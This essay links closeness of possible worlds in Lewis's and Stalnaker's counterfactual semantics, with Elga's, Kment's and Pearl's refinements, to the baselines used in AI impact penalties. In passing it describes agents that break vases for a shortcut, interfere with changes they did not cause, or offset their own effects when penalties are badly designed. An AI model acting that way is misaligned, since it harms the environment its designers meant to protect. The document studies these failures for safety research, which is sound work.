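# Closeness of possible worlds in counterfactual semantics and AI impact penalties

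## What do counterfactuals and impact penalties have in common?

A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. Since the late 1960s, many philosophers have held that a counterfactual is true when C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the two standard versions of this account. In AI safety research, an impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed its environment. Most versions measure this change as the distance between what happened and what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

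The philosophers and the AI researchers both need to pick out a course of events that never took place, and both talk about closeness or distance when they do. It is less clear whether they mean the same thing by those words.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulated room with a conveyor belt. A vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and an agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the agent does so, what has it changed?

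When an agent saves a vase from breaking by moving it slightly to one side, the room ends up almost the same as it was at the start. But people who ask what somebody changed usually want to compare the outcome with what would have happened without that person's action. Here, that comparison depends on the counterfactual that the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

Researchers describe rooms like this in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is everything the simulation records about the room at one moment, such as where the agent and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step, the agent takes an *action*, such as moving one square to the left, and the simulation's rules determine the next state from the current state and the action.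 The *reward* is a number the agent receives for what it did. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Impact penalties address a gap in rewards, which normally cover the task and leave out the rest of the world. If an agent is rewarded for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path, nothing in the reward discourages walking through the vase. A designer could forbid harmful effects one by one, but *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the list would be long, that every item would depend on what people value, and that a single omission could lead to catastrophe. "Have fewer side effects" might be simpler to specify. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans,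 2021) adds that a crude rule could work because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so large changes are more often bad than good.

The worry now extends beyond toy rooms. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces it from reinforcement learning to language models that operate software tools, where researchers have so far looked for risky actions mostly during evaluation and much less during training.

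### The penalised reward

With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each step

r − β · d(state; baseline)

where r is the ordinary reward for the task. The rest of the formula contains three choices, which the designer can make separately.

The *baseline* is the state with which the designer compares the actual one, such as the starting state or the state that a run of no-ops would have produced. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that the side-effects literature often uses the scenario in which the agent does not act. It cautions that the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. In the belt room, for example, the inaction baseline contains a broken vase, which nobody wants.

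The *deviation measure*, d, takes the actual state and the baseline and returns a number. It might count altered features of the room or measure how much the agent's later options have shrunk.

The *weight*, β, sets how many points of reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues explain its purpose with the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase, so a ban on all irreversible changes would rule out omelettes too. A weight can allow the omelette and still protect the vase. Suppose, for illustration, that walking through the vase gains the agent 1 point, that the omelette is worth 50, and that d scores either breakage as 1. With any β between 1 and 50, the agent walks round the vase and still breaks the eggs. If β is below 1, it also breaks the vase, and if β is above 50, it doesn't make the omelette.

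That range is wide only because of the numbers chosen. If the shortcut had been worth more than the omelette, no weight would have worked. Designers often search for β by starting high, where the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. As Lindner and colleagues point out, lowering it in fixed steps can jump straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

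None of this explains what justifies a claim about the baseline. The designer of a simulation can rerun it with the agent doing nothing. Outside a simulation, a claim about what would have happened had the agent done nothing is another counterfactual, and we still need an account of what makes it true.

### The closest world

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. A state describes only one moment of one world. The agent does nothing about the vase in a great many possible worlds. The vase breaks in some of them, but in others the belt jams, a visitor catches the vase, or gravity fails. The counterfactual "if the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken" can't be about all of these worlds, because then it would be false, and so would nearly every other counterfactual.

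Lewis opened his 1973 book on counterfactuals with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) quotes his explanation, which amounts to saying that kangaroos topple over in the situations where they have no tails and everything else is as much like our own situation as the missing tails permit.

Five years earlier, Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, had reached a similar idea by asking how a person decides whether to believe a conditional, "if A, then C". On his account, the person adds A to their stock of beliefs, changes their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and checks whether they now believe C. To get from belief to truth, he replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world where A holds and as little else as possible has changed from the actual world. The conditional is true if C is true in that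 world, and false if C is false there.

Stalnaker put this formally with a *selection function*, f, which takes an antecedent and a world and returns a world:

"If A, then C" is true at world w exactly when C is true at f(A, w).

The function must return a world where A is true. If A is already true at w, the function must return w itself, since no other world resembles w as much as w does. Many functions satisfy these rules, and for Stalnaker the choice among them depends on the context in which people speak.

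*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) gives a more roundabout version. If A is possible, the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

Lewis's definition is less direct because Stalnaker's function f must return exactly one world, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* calls uniqueness. Sometimes several worlds tie for closest. If the agent had stepped aside, it might have gone left or right, and the two worlds could be equally close to the actual one. Stalnaker's f must still return one of them, whereas on Lewis's definition neither "it would have gone left" nor "it would have gone right" is true. In other cases there is no closest world at all. Suppose the belt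 had run faster than it did. For any increase in speed, half that increase would give a closer world. Lewis's definition still works here, because it requires only that some faster-belt world with C is closer to the actual world than every faster-belt world without it.

On either version, adding to the antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. In Stalnaker's example, "If this match were struck, it would light" may well be true, but "If this match had spent the previous night in water and were struck, it would light" is false. The two judgments are consistent because the sentences concern different worlds. In the closest worlds where the match is struck, it is dry, as it actually is. The worlds where it is both soaked and struck are further away, and in the closest of those it doesn't light. An account on which "if" always covered the same set of worlds could not allow this.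 If the match lit in every world in the set where it was struck, it would also light in every one where it was soaked and struck.

In *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis defines the closest antecedent-worlds using only a similarity ordering, which is a ranking of worlds by how close they are to a given world. The ranking shows which of two worlds is closer, but not by how much. An impact penalty has to be a number, because the designer subtracts it from the reward.

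### Selection and measurement

Closeness seems to have two roles in an impact penalty, *selection* and *measurement*. The baseline determines which alternative world to compare with the actual one, and the deviation measure determines how far the actual outcome is from that alternative.

Lewis had to separate the same two jobs within a single English sentence because of an argument he credits to Pavel Tichý and, in a slightly different form, to Richard J. Hall. The argument uses pairs of counterfactuals that both seem true, such as "If A had happened, the world would be very different" and "If A and B had both happened, the world would not be very different." In the belt room, for example, the vase would be in a very different condition if the agent had done nothing, but not if the agent had done nothing and the belt had jammed.

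Suppose that the same similarity relation governs both "if" and "very different". The first sentence of the pair then implies that the closest worlds where the agent does nothing lie beyond some threshold of difference. The sentence about the jam implies that some worlds where the agent does nothing and the belt jams lie within that threshold. Since these are also worlds where the agent does nothing, some do-nothing worlds would be closer than the closest ones, which is impossible.

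Lewis concluded that the similarity relation that determines which worlds the "if" takes us to need not agree with the one we use when we judge that something is "very different". He thought this unsurprising because even our explicit judgements of similarity shift readily with context. He advised using the counterfactuals we already know to be true to work out which relation governs the "if", rather than trusting the first relation that comes to mind. Starr makes the related point that neither Stalnaker nor Lewis claimed that everyday similarity settles the truth of counterfactuals. Counterfactuals about things being "very different" are not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives as its first example the remark that the Americas would be very different if colonial powers had not invaded.

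A requirement of low impact has exactly this form. It demands that the following be true of the agent: *if it had done nothing, the world would not be very different from how it is.* Neither Lewis nor the impact-penalty papers named above apply his argument in this way; the application is an inference from reading them side by side. In Stalnaker's notation the mapping runs as follows. Let w be the actual world, in which the agent has acted, and let N be the antecedent "the agent did nothing". Then f(N, w) is the closest world in which the agent did nothing. The baseline is the state of that world at the moment of comparison, and the penalty is

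β · d(state of w; state of f(N, w)).

In the penalty, selection happens inside f, and d measures the difference. Lewis's sentence separates selection from measurement in the same way, though its "very different" is a yes-or-no judgement and the penalty uses a quantity.

It would be a bad mistake to use d both to choose the baseline and to measure impact. Suppose a designer chose as the baseline whichever do-nothing outcome was nearest to the actual outcome according to d. In the belt room, that would be the outcome in which the belt jams and the vase survives, so the agent's rescue of the vase would count as no change. By the same rule, an agent that burned the house down would be compared with worlds in which it did nothing and lightning burned the house down, so it would receive almost no penalty. The baseline has to keep the weather and the belt running as they actually ran, even when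 this produces an outcome very unlike the real one. Lewis met the corresponding requirement for counterfactuals by explicitly ranking the respects in which worlds may differ.

Rerunning a simulation involves a decision about what matters for selecting the counterfactual world. The designer goes back to an earlier state, feeds in no-ops and reads off the result. This holds the starting state and the rules fixed and lets everything downstream of them vary. The decision is easy to overlook because no similarity ordering appears in the code.

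AI researchers have come close to this way of dividing the problem. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wrote the penalised goal as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight. They informally described low impact as a world with the AI switched on that is "not too dissimilar" from the world without it, which is close to Lewis's wording. But they selected worlds by conditional probability, asking what the world is probably like *given that* the AI was never switched on. They concede in a footnote that counterfactual suppositions might serve better for anyone interested in what the AI causes rather than what its being on is evidence for. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) list a "baseline problem" and an "impact measure problem" separately, alongside the problem of the agent's imperfect model of the world. They take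 the long philosophical literature on counterfactuals and causation as a hint that baselines are harder than they look, but don't explore it further.

The two fields apply different tests for success, which limits the parallel between them. Lewis's similarity ordering has to fit how people use counterfactuals, so it is wrong if it makes a plainly true counterfactual false. The designer of an impact penalty judges a baseline by how it makes the agent behave. Even a baseline that matches in every detail what would really have happened can reward the agent for doing something stupid.

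Separating the baseline from the deviation measure helps designers locate faults. Krakovna and colleagues ran an agent in several small simulated rooms with every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. They traced two kinds of bad behaviour to the baseline: *interference*, in which the agent stops changes it did not cause, and *offsetting*, in which it undoes the results of its own actions. A third fault came from the deviation measure. With one of the measures, the penalty was no larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, whichever baseline they used.

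## How does Lewis decide which world is closest?

Suppose that President Nixon had a button that would launch the American nuclear missiles, that the system never failed, and that he never pressed the button. Most people would accept the counterfactual "If Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear holocaust would have followed." In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine used a sentence of this kind against Lewis. A world where Nixon presses the button but the signal fades in the wire, and people go to work the next day as usual, is much more like ours than a world with its cities in ruins. So if the closest world is the one that most resembles ours, the signal would have faded, and the counterfactual is false.

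Fine's objection assumes that closeness is everyday resemblance. Bennett, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, says this is a misunderstanding, though he grants that some of Lewis's phrasing suggests it. Lewis advised starting from counterfactuals whose truth values we already know, so he took the Nixon sentence as true and asked how a similarity ordering must weigh different respects of similarity to make it true. This answers Fine, but because the account was built to fit the Nixon sentence, the evidence for it has to come from other cases.

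### Four worlds in which Nixon presses the button

Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike through any stretch of time. So no world where Nixon presses the button can share our past exactly and also obey our laws throughout. Lewis called an event in another world a *miracle* if it breaks the laws of the actual world. He then compared four candidates for the closest world.

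- **w1** is exactly like our world until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a small miracle occurs: a few extra neurons fire in his brain. He presses the button, events follow our laws from then on, and the missiles destroy the cities.
- **w2** contains no miracle. Since it obeys our laws and differs from our world at one moment, it differs at every moment, however far back we look.
- **w3** begins like w1, but a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no war. Nixon still remembers what he did, his fingerprint is on the button, and light from the room carries an image of the act into space. The later history of w3 is very similar to ours but never exactly the same.
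- **w4** also begins like w1. After Nixon presses the button, a huge miracle removes the signal, the fingerprint, the memory, the light and every other trace. From then on w4 is exactly like our world again, which is called *reconvergence*.

The holocaust happens in w1, so the counterfactual is true only if w1 is closer than the other three.

Lewis counts w1 as closer than w2 even though only w1 breaks a law, so a long stretch of exact match must matter more than avoiding a small miracle. Some philosophers dispute this. According to Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Bennett's 1984 account held that the closest worlds obey our laws perfectly and so have a different past. Bennett later criticised that account himself. *Special-science counterfactuals* suggests that many counterfactuals in sciences such as biology and economics may require neither a miracle nor a different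 past. These sciences describe the world at a higher level than fundamental physics, and events may be undetermined at that level even if physics is deterministic.

The comparison with w3 deals with Fine's objection. The second miracle in w3 makes the whole later history nearly the same as ours. If w1 is still closer, near-sameness must count for very little, even when it spares millions of lives. In w4 the match is exact, both before and after a short interval, so w4 would win easily if match were all that mattered. It must lose because of the size of its miracle. From these results Lewis drew up four priorities:

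1. Most important is to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next is to make the region of space and time that matches exactly as large as possible.
3. After that comes avoiding small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity has little or no importance, even in matters that people care about greatly.

Lewis was not sure whether the last priority should have little weight or none. "Different cases come out differently," he wrote, "and I would like to know why." The puzzling cases included Tichý's example of a man's hat and Sidney Morgenbesser's example of a coin, both of which involve chance.

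### Backtracking and Analysis 1

None of the priorities refers to the past or the future, yet we treat the two very differently when we reason about counterfactuals. If Nixon had pressed the button, the next day would have been different, but not the day before.

Lewis illustrated the exceptions with an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him as usual. Reasoning like this, from a supposition about the present to a different past, is called *backtracking*.

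Lewis thought that each conclusion was right in its own context. Counterfactuals are vague, and a listener who hears a backtracking argument will interpret them in a way that gives the speaker a chance of being right. The effect soon wears off. If someone asks whether Jim loses anything through his pride, we answer that he doesn't, because Jack would have refused anyway. We are then assuming again that the quarrel happened. Lewis also noticed that people tend to use phrases like "would have to have been" when they backtrack. He meant his priorities only for the standard interpretation, on which the past stays as it was.

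The simplest way to keep the past fixed is to require it. Lewis wrote out such a rule and called it Analysis 1. Take an antecedent A about a particular time. The relevant worlds are those that meet four conditions:

- A is true there.
- They match our world exactly until a short transition period before that time.
- They obey our laws afterwards.
- In between, they differ from our world no more than A requires.

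The counterfactual is true if C holds in all of these worlds.

The transition period prevents absurd jumps. Suppose a match lies a foot from the striking surface, and we ask what would have happened if someone had struck it at noon. If the past had to stay the same right up to noon, the match would have to cross that foot instantly.

Analysis 1 handles ordinary cases well, and Lewis called it "an instructive error, not a dead loss". He objected that it covers too little, because counterfactuals such as "If kangaroos had no tails" and "If gravity went by the inverse cube of distance" are not about any particular time. He also thought it rules out too much. Kment gives the example of a traveller who sets the dial of a time machine to 1600 and arrives in that year. It seems true that if he had set it to 1500, he would have arrived in 1500, and so the past would have been different. Time travel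 may never happen, but Lewis didn't want to rule it out by the definition of "if". He wanted the fixity of the past to follow from the priorities together with the way our world happens to be.

Analysis 1 closely matches how a do-nothing baseline is computed by rerunning a simulation, although Lewis was writing about English sentences and did not draw this comparison. If A is "the agent did nothing from step t onwards", the no-ops make A true, the state saved just before t has the matching past, and the simulation's rules correspond to the laws.

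If the agent's program is deterministic and would have chosen another action at t, overriding that choice is a small miracle in Lewis's sense. No transition period is necessary, because the agent can take a no-op from any state.

Lewis's objections to Analysis 1 hardly matter to this designer, because the designer asks about only one kind of antecedent, in a program that runs only forwards. Lewis could not rely on Analysis 1's stipulation, so he needed another reason why w4 is less close than w1.

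### Elga's egg

His reason was that leaving our history takes only a small miracle, while returning to it takes a big one. He attributed this to what he called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event leaves many separate traces, and he held that many different combinations of them would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to determine that the event took place. Few things before the event determine it in this way. One of his examples was a wave spreading out from a point, where any small sample of it would determine what happened at the source.

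Dunn points out in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* that a small sample of a wave doesn't determine its source, because the same patch of disturbance could exist with no wave around it. Deducing the source from the laws requires the complete state of the world at some moment, and an earlier moment would work just as well. Traces make it reasonable to infer what happened, but Lewis's priorities cover only fundamental laws and matching facts, not evidence.

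Bennett had already shown that the laws alone don't guarantee that it takes a large miracle for one world to rejoin another's history. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so we can take the state of w1 just after the extra neurons fire and work out what must have come before it. The result is a world with a lawful past of its own and the same holocaust. w1 has a different past from that world and joins its history through a small miracle. Lewis replied that such a world lacks certain asymmetries in time that ours has as a matter of fact. That left open whether a small miracle is also enough to rejoin the history of a world like ours.

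In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that a small violation of our laws of nature can be enough to make a world with a different past match ours from some time onwards. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Elga looks for a world where she never cracks the egg but which is exactly like ours from 8:05 onwards.

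He begins by imagining that at 8:05 every particle reverses its velocity. Under Newton's laws, events then run backward. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it. This takes extraordinary coordination among the particles. Very many microscopic arrangements would look like the same cooked egg at the same temperature, and in nearly all of them the egg sits there and cools. The few that send it back into its shell are scattered among the others in tiny specks and thin strands, so almost any small change to one of them destroys the coordination.

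So Elga moves a few molecules in the pan. They strike their neighbours at slightly different angles, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan.

The same reasoning applies to our own past. We can take the actual state of the world at 8:05, without reversing any velocities, and make the corresponding small change to the pan. If we then run the laws backwards, the coordinated motions that would have led back to Gretta and the eggshell are disrupted, and we get a past in which she never cracked the egg. A world with this past has a different history from ours until 8:05, when a tiny miracle puts a few molecules where they actually were. From then on, it matches our world exactly.

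In the past of Elga's world, the egg began long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan, became steadily fresher, and then warmed up. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has a videotape that appears to show her doing so, but she never did. Elga argues that Lewis was wrong to assume that a world without the cracking would contain no traces of it just before the miracle, so that the miracle would have to produce them all. In Elga's world the traces are already there, and they arose lawfully, through what looks like coordination among particles.

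Elga thinks it is plausible that a small enough change will do, but he treats this as an empirical claim, not a theorem. Whether it holds depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, because the disturbance has to spread. The problem is common by that standard, and he lists milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping as examples.

Lewis's priorities then don't clearly separate Elga's world from a world like w1, in which a small miracle just before 8:00 makes Gretta put the egg away. Each has one small miracle. The world like w1 matches ours before its miracle, while Elga's matches ours afterward, and the second priority counts only how much matches. *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?* (Dohrn 2019) spells out the consequences. If Elga's world is closer, it is true that if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg, she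 wouldn't have taken one out of the refrigerator at 7:55. If the two worlds tie, we can't even say that there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05.

### Lawful events that count like miracles

According to a report by Bennett that Dohrn cites, Lewis replied that "counter-entropic funnybusiness" should make a world dissimilar from ours in the way that miracles do. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it increases in processes like cooking and rotting. The reply gives the right result for the egg, but it doesn't explain which lawful events count as funnybusiness.

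Dunn tries to make this precise by adding the laws of the special sciences to the priorities. One of these is the second law of thermodynamics, which says that heat does not flow by itself from a cooler place to a hotter one. The egg in Elga's world warms up by drawing heat from its cooler surroundings, which violates this law but not Newton's laws. Dunn ranks avoiding such violations fourth, above only approximate similarity. That is enough to break a tie, but if Elga's world matched ours over a larger region, the second priority would already make it closer, and the second law would not affect the ranking.

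Dohrn's objection is more general. Dunn supports his addition with the counterfactual that if the apple harvest had exceeded demand, the price of apples would have fallen, which seems to rely on a law of economics. Dohrn answers that economic laws need no special weight here. If we just hold fixed how apple traders behave, sellers would compete for too few buyers and the price would fall. He also sees no reason why a biologist's counterfactuals should preserve the laws of economics. He concludes that Dunn's proposal fails, though he thinks Lewis's original priorities might survive if a fundamental law turned out to underlie the one-way behaviour of heat.

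Lewis had made a similar move years before, for worlds whose laws involve chance. In such a world, a return to our history may need no miracle. After Nixon presses the button, a long series of chance events could remove the signal, the fingerprint and the light, so that the world matches ours exactly without breaking any law. Williams (2007) observes in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity* that this would make absurd counterfactuals true. For example, if a man walked along a cliff one day and played football the next, we would have to say that he would still have played football if he had thrown himself off the cliff.

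Lewis called such a coincidence a *quasi-miracle* and counted it against similarity as heavily as a big miracle. The outcomes of a quasi-miracle must be improbable and also form a remarkable pattern, as when a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random produces a 950-page dissertation on anti-realism. Low probability alone is not enough, since any exact sequence of a million coin tosses is extremely improbable.

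In 2005 John Hawthorne raised several problems for this proposal, and Williams thinks that most of them succeed. Suppose a particular monkey's brain is in a state that gives it a 20 per cent chance of typing a readable dissertation if it starts now. We shouldn't say that it would type junk. But each exact way of typing a dissertation is both improbable and remarkable, so on Lewis's account all of those worlds are further away and "it would type junk" is true. Lewis could reply that nothing is remarkable unless it would surprise a fully informed observer. Williams objects that this explains counterfactuals with another counterfactual.

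Hawthorne's coin case is harder for Lewis to answer. It involves so many fair coins, each tossed a million times, that at least one would almost certainly land heads every time. Because a million heads from any particular coin would be a quasi-miracle, Lewis must say of each coin that it would not have landed heads every time. Together these statements imply that none of the coins would have done so, which is plainly wrong.

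Williams replaces remarkableness with *typicality*. A world is typical by the standards of its laws if it has the simple overall properties that those laws make highly probable. In a long series of fair coin tosses, for example, about half land heads, and heads-tails-heads turns up about as often as tails-heads-tails. He identifies typicality with mathematical randomness, so it doesn't depend on what people find surprising. His first priority is to avoid a world that is atypical as a whole, and his third is to avoid small, local atypicalities. A million heads in a row is atypical if only one coin is tossed, but the laws make such a run likely somewhere among an enormous number of coins, so Williams need not say of any particular coin that it would not have landed heads every time.

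But Williams himself raises a problem for this solution. Suppose the actual world already contains infinitely many tosses of a fair coin. Runs of a million heads are then bound to occur somewhere. If I had tossed a coin another million times, a world where all my tosses landed heads would be just as typical overall as one where the run of heads happened elsewhere. The account therefore no longer implies that my coin would not have landed heads every time. Williams responds by giving extra weight to atypicalities near the place under discussion. This gives the result he wants, but little else justifies the extra weight.

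### Same fact, same explanation

In the Nixon and egg cases, the troublesome worlds match ours after the antecedent, but the match comes about in the wrong way. Kment proposes a rule that applies directly to such cases: a shared fact makes two worlds closer if and only if it has the same explanation in both.

Kment supports the rule with the example of a lottery inside a sealed box. Someone presses a button, and a random device sends a signal to one of two further devices, B or C, either of which can pick the winning ticket at random. The signal goes to B, B picks ticket 17, and the number appears on a display outside. Nothing else ever passes into or out of the box. Almost everyone he asked saw no reason to think that ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. But a world where C also picks 17 matches ours exactly everywhere outside the box for the rest of time. Lewis's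 second priority therefore makes that world closer than any in which C picks another number, and wrongly implies that ticket 17 would still have won.

Suppose you were watching the draw on television and turned down an offer of ticket 17. Most people agree that if you had bought it, you would have won. The result of the draw has the same causes whether or not you buy the ticket, so we hold it fixed. If C does the picking, buying the ticket changes the causes, so we don't hold the result fixed. This gives an answer to Lewis's question about why different cases come out differently. It also shows that exact match can be worthless, just as approximate similarity can.

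Kment's revised priorities put sameness of laws first, then avoiding big miracles, then matching facts that have the same explanation, and last avoiding small miracles. He also allows laws to have exceptions. Otherwise a single miracle would mean the other world had different laws, and the facts those laws explain would no longer have the same explanation as in our world.

Kment tests the priorities on Fred, who filed his tax return late and received a penalty. If Fred had filed on time, he would not have been penalised. A world in which he files on time but is fined anyway, because of a tiny miracle in a tax-office computer, shares one more fact with ours, the fine. But the late postmark helps to explain the fine only in our world, so the shared fine doesn't make the other world closer, and the extra miracle makes it more distant. The cooked egg in Elga's world doesn't add to closeness either,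 because it came from slime and so has a different explanation from the egg in ours. Kment also doesn't need quasi-miracles to handle the possibility that chance events cancel Nixon's signal. He accepts that history might have returned to its course, however improbably.

The rule also works for the case of the agent that burned the house down, although Kment was not writing about artificial agents. In a world where lightning burns the same house, the ruins are the same but have a different explanation, so they would not make that world any closer.

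Kment admits that his rule is only an approximation. Suppose Susie made a phone call ten years ago that helped set up a lottery. Most people think that if she had used another phone of the same model, today's draw would have had the same result, though its causal history would have been slightly different. Counting only the factors that actively produce a fact, and ignoring those in the background, could accommodate this judgment, but it causes a problem in the Nixon case. If Nixon had pressed the button and the signal had fizzled out by chance, the same active factors as in our world would have produced an ordinary morning in Moscow. Fizzling would then be closer than war, when we want to say only that either might have happened. Kment leaves both this problem and the late-divergence objection, which is about when the imagined history should branch off, for further work.

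Jonathan Schaffer had earlier proposed a similar restriction, counting a match only in regions that are causally independent of the antecedent. Dohrn considers this general approach the most promising answer to Elga. It is a problem mainly for Lewis, who wanted to define causation through counterfactuals and cannot do so if closeness already depends on causes. Schaffer replies that facts about causes and counterfactuals could both depend on the pattern of events, even if neither concept can be defined without the other. Kment isn't trying to define causation through counterfactuals, so he can take causation and explanation as given.

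## What do causal models put in place of closeness?

Kment and Schaffer use facts about causes to help decide which world is closest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaces the ranking of worlds with a description of what depends on what. He changes one item in the description and works out what follows.

A *causal model* consists of variables and equations. Some variables are *exogenous*, which means their values come from outside the model. Each of the others has one equation, which gives its value in terms of other variables. The equations run in one direction. If an equation makes a fire depend on lightning, changing the lightning can change the fire, but not the other way around. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving all the other equations unchanged.

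### The vase in three equations

The conveyor-belt room needs only a small model. The one below is an illustration and does not come from Krakovna and colleagues. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two are exogenous: Program (the agent's program tells it to rescue the vase) and Motor (the belt's motor works). The equations are:

- Take = Program. The agent takes the vase off the belt if its program tells it to.
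- Run = Motor. The belt runs if the motor works.
- Break = Run × (1 − Take). The vase breaks if the belt runs and the agent leaves the vase there.

Suppose an observer sees the agent take the vase off the belt and sees that the belt keeps running. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for working out whether the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

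1. *Abduction* works back from what happened to the exogenous variables. The agent took the vase, so Program is 1. The belt ran, so Motor is 1.
2. *Action* makes the antecedent true by an intervention. The equation Take = Program goes, and Take = 0 replaces it.
3. *Prediction* solves the altered model. Motor is still 1, so Run is 1, and Break is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The vase would have broken.

| Variable | What happened | With Take set to 0 |
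|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 1 |
| Motor | 1 | 1 |
| Take | 1 | 0 |
| Run | 1 | 1 |
| Break | 0 | 1 |

None of the steps compares worlds for similarity. In the right-hand column Program is still 1, but the agent does nothing. Pearl says "principled mini-surgeries" on the equations replace the small miracles that Lewis needed for such cases. The procedure doesn't backtrack, because no equation leads from Take to Program.

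The steps also work with probabilities. Suppose the motor fails one time in ten, and the observer saw the rescue but not the belt. A vase off the belt stays whole whether or not the belt runs, so the observer learns nothing about the motor. The probability that the vase would have broken without the rescue is therefore 0.9.

Pearl uses a well-known pair of sentences to explain why abduction alone isn't enough. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge the first, we keep Kennedy's death fixed and treat Oswald's innocence as new evidence. To judge the second, we rerun history with Oswald not shooting and leave open whether Kennedy dies. Armstrong and Levinstein's conditional probabilities work like the first sentence, because they treat the AI's being off as evidence.

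### Pearl's case against similarity

Pearl sees an advantage in basing counterfactuals on the mechanisms at work in a situation rather than on an abstract notion of similarity. He applies this to Fine's objection about Nixon. If the model has an equation that makes war depend on the button, setting the button to "pressed" leaves that equation in place, and war follows. A world where someone has also disconnected the switch contains a change that the antecedent didn't require.

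The same feature avoids the problem of Elga's egg, although Pearl's argument concerns only Nixon. An equation makes the cooked egg in the pan depend on Gretta's cracking the egg. When we set the cracking to 0, the pan is empty at 8:05. We never hold the cooked egg fixed and calculate a past for it, so we never derive the puddle of slime.

This success depends a good deal on what the modeller puts into the model. Pearl's equations have a causal direction from the start, so they can't help a philosopher who, like Lewis, wants to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. This isn't a problem for a designer who only wants a baseline.

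Pearl also grants that we can add similarity back afterward. Lewis described an operation called *imaging*, which moves the probability of each world where the antecedent is false to the closest worlds where it is true. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) shows that imaging gives the same probabilities as an intervention under two conditions. Worlds with the same history up to the action must count as equally close, and they must share the moved probability in proportion to the probability they already had. This similarity depends only on the past, much as in Lewis's Analysis 1.

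### Which causal models fit a closeness ordering?

In 1998 David Galles and Pearl claimed that *recursive* causal models put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those that Lewis's framework already imposes. A model is recursive if we can list its variables so that each depends only on those earlier in the list. The vase model is recursive. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that the claim needs correcting.

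Turning a recursive model into a ranking of worlds is fairly easy. Each combination of values is a world, and the closest world is the one that results from the intervention. The model's equations determine this ranking, and everyday resemblance plays no part. In Halpern's example, lightning struck, an arsonist dropped a match, and the forest burned. If either would have been enough to start the fire, the closest world without the match still has a fire. If the wood was so wet that it took both, the closest world without the match has no fire. A simple count of matching facts would favour the burning forest in both cases, because that world differs from ours only in the match.

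Halpern proves that every recursive model yields a ranking that makes the same counterfactuals true, as long as the antecedents contain no "or". He also proves the converse for those of Lewis's structures whose variables we can list in the same one-way order. Recursive models therefore match only some of Lewis's structures.

Recursive models exclude the following case, adapted from an example of Halpern's. No party took place. If there had been a party and Ann had gone, Bob would have gone, and if there had been a party and Bob had gone, Ann would have gone. But if there had been a party, neither would have gone. Lewis's framework allows this, because a world with a party and no guests may be closer than a world with both guests. In a recursive model, one of the two, say Ann, must come earlier in the list of variables, so setting Bob's attendance can't affect hers. If she would go to a party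 that Bob attends, she would go to the party anyway, which contradicts the assumption that neither would have gone.

Pearl told Halpern that he had meant the restriction to recursive cases to apply to Lewis's structures too. Read that way, the claim is in a sense correct, but Halpern shows that the argument for it fails. The same argument would also cover a slightly wider class of models, which can contain loops but still have exactly one solution after every intervention, and some of these models fit no closeness ordering.

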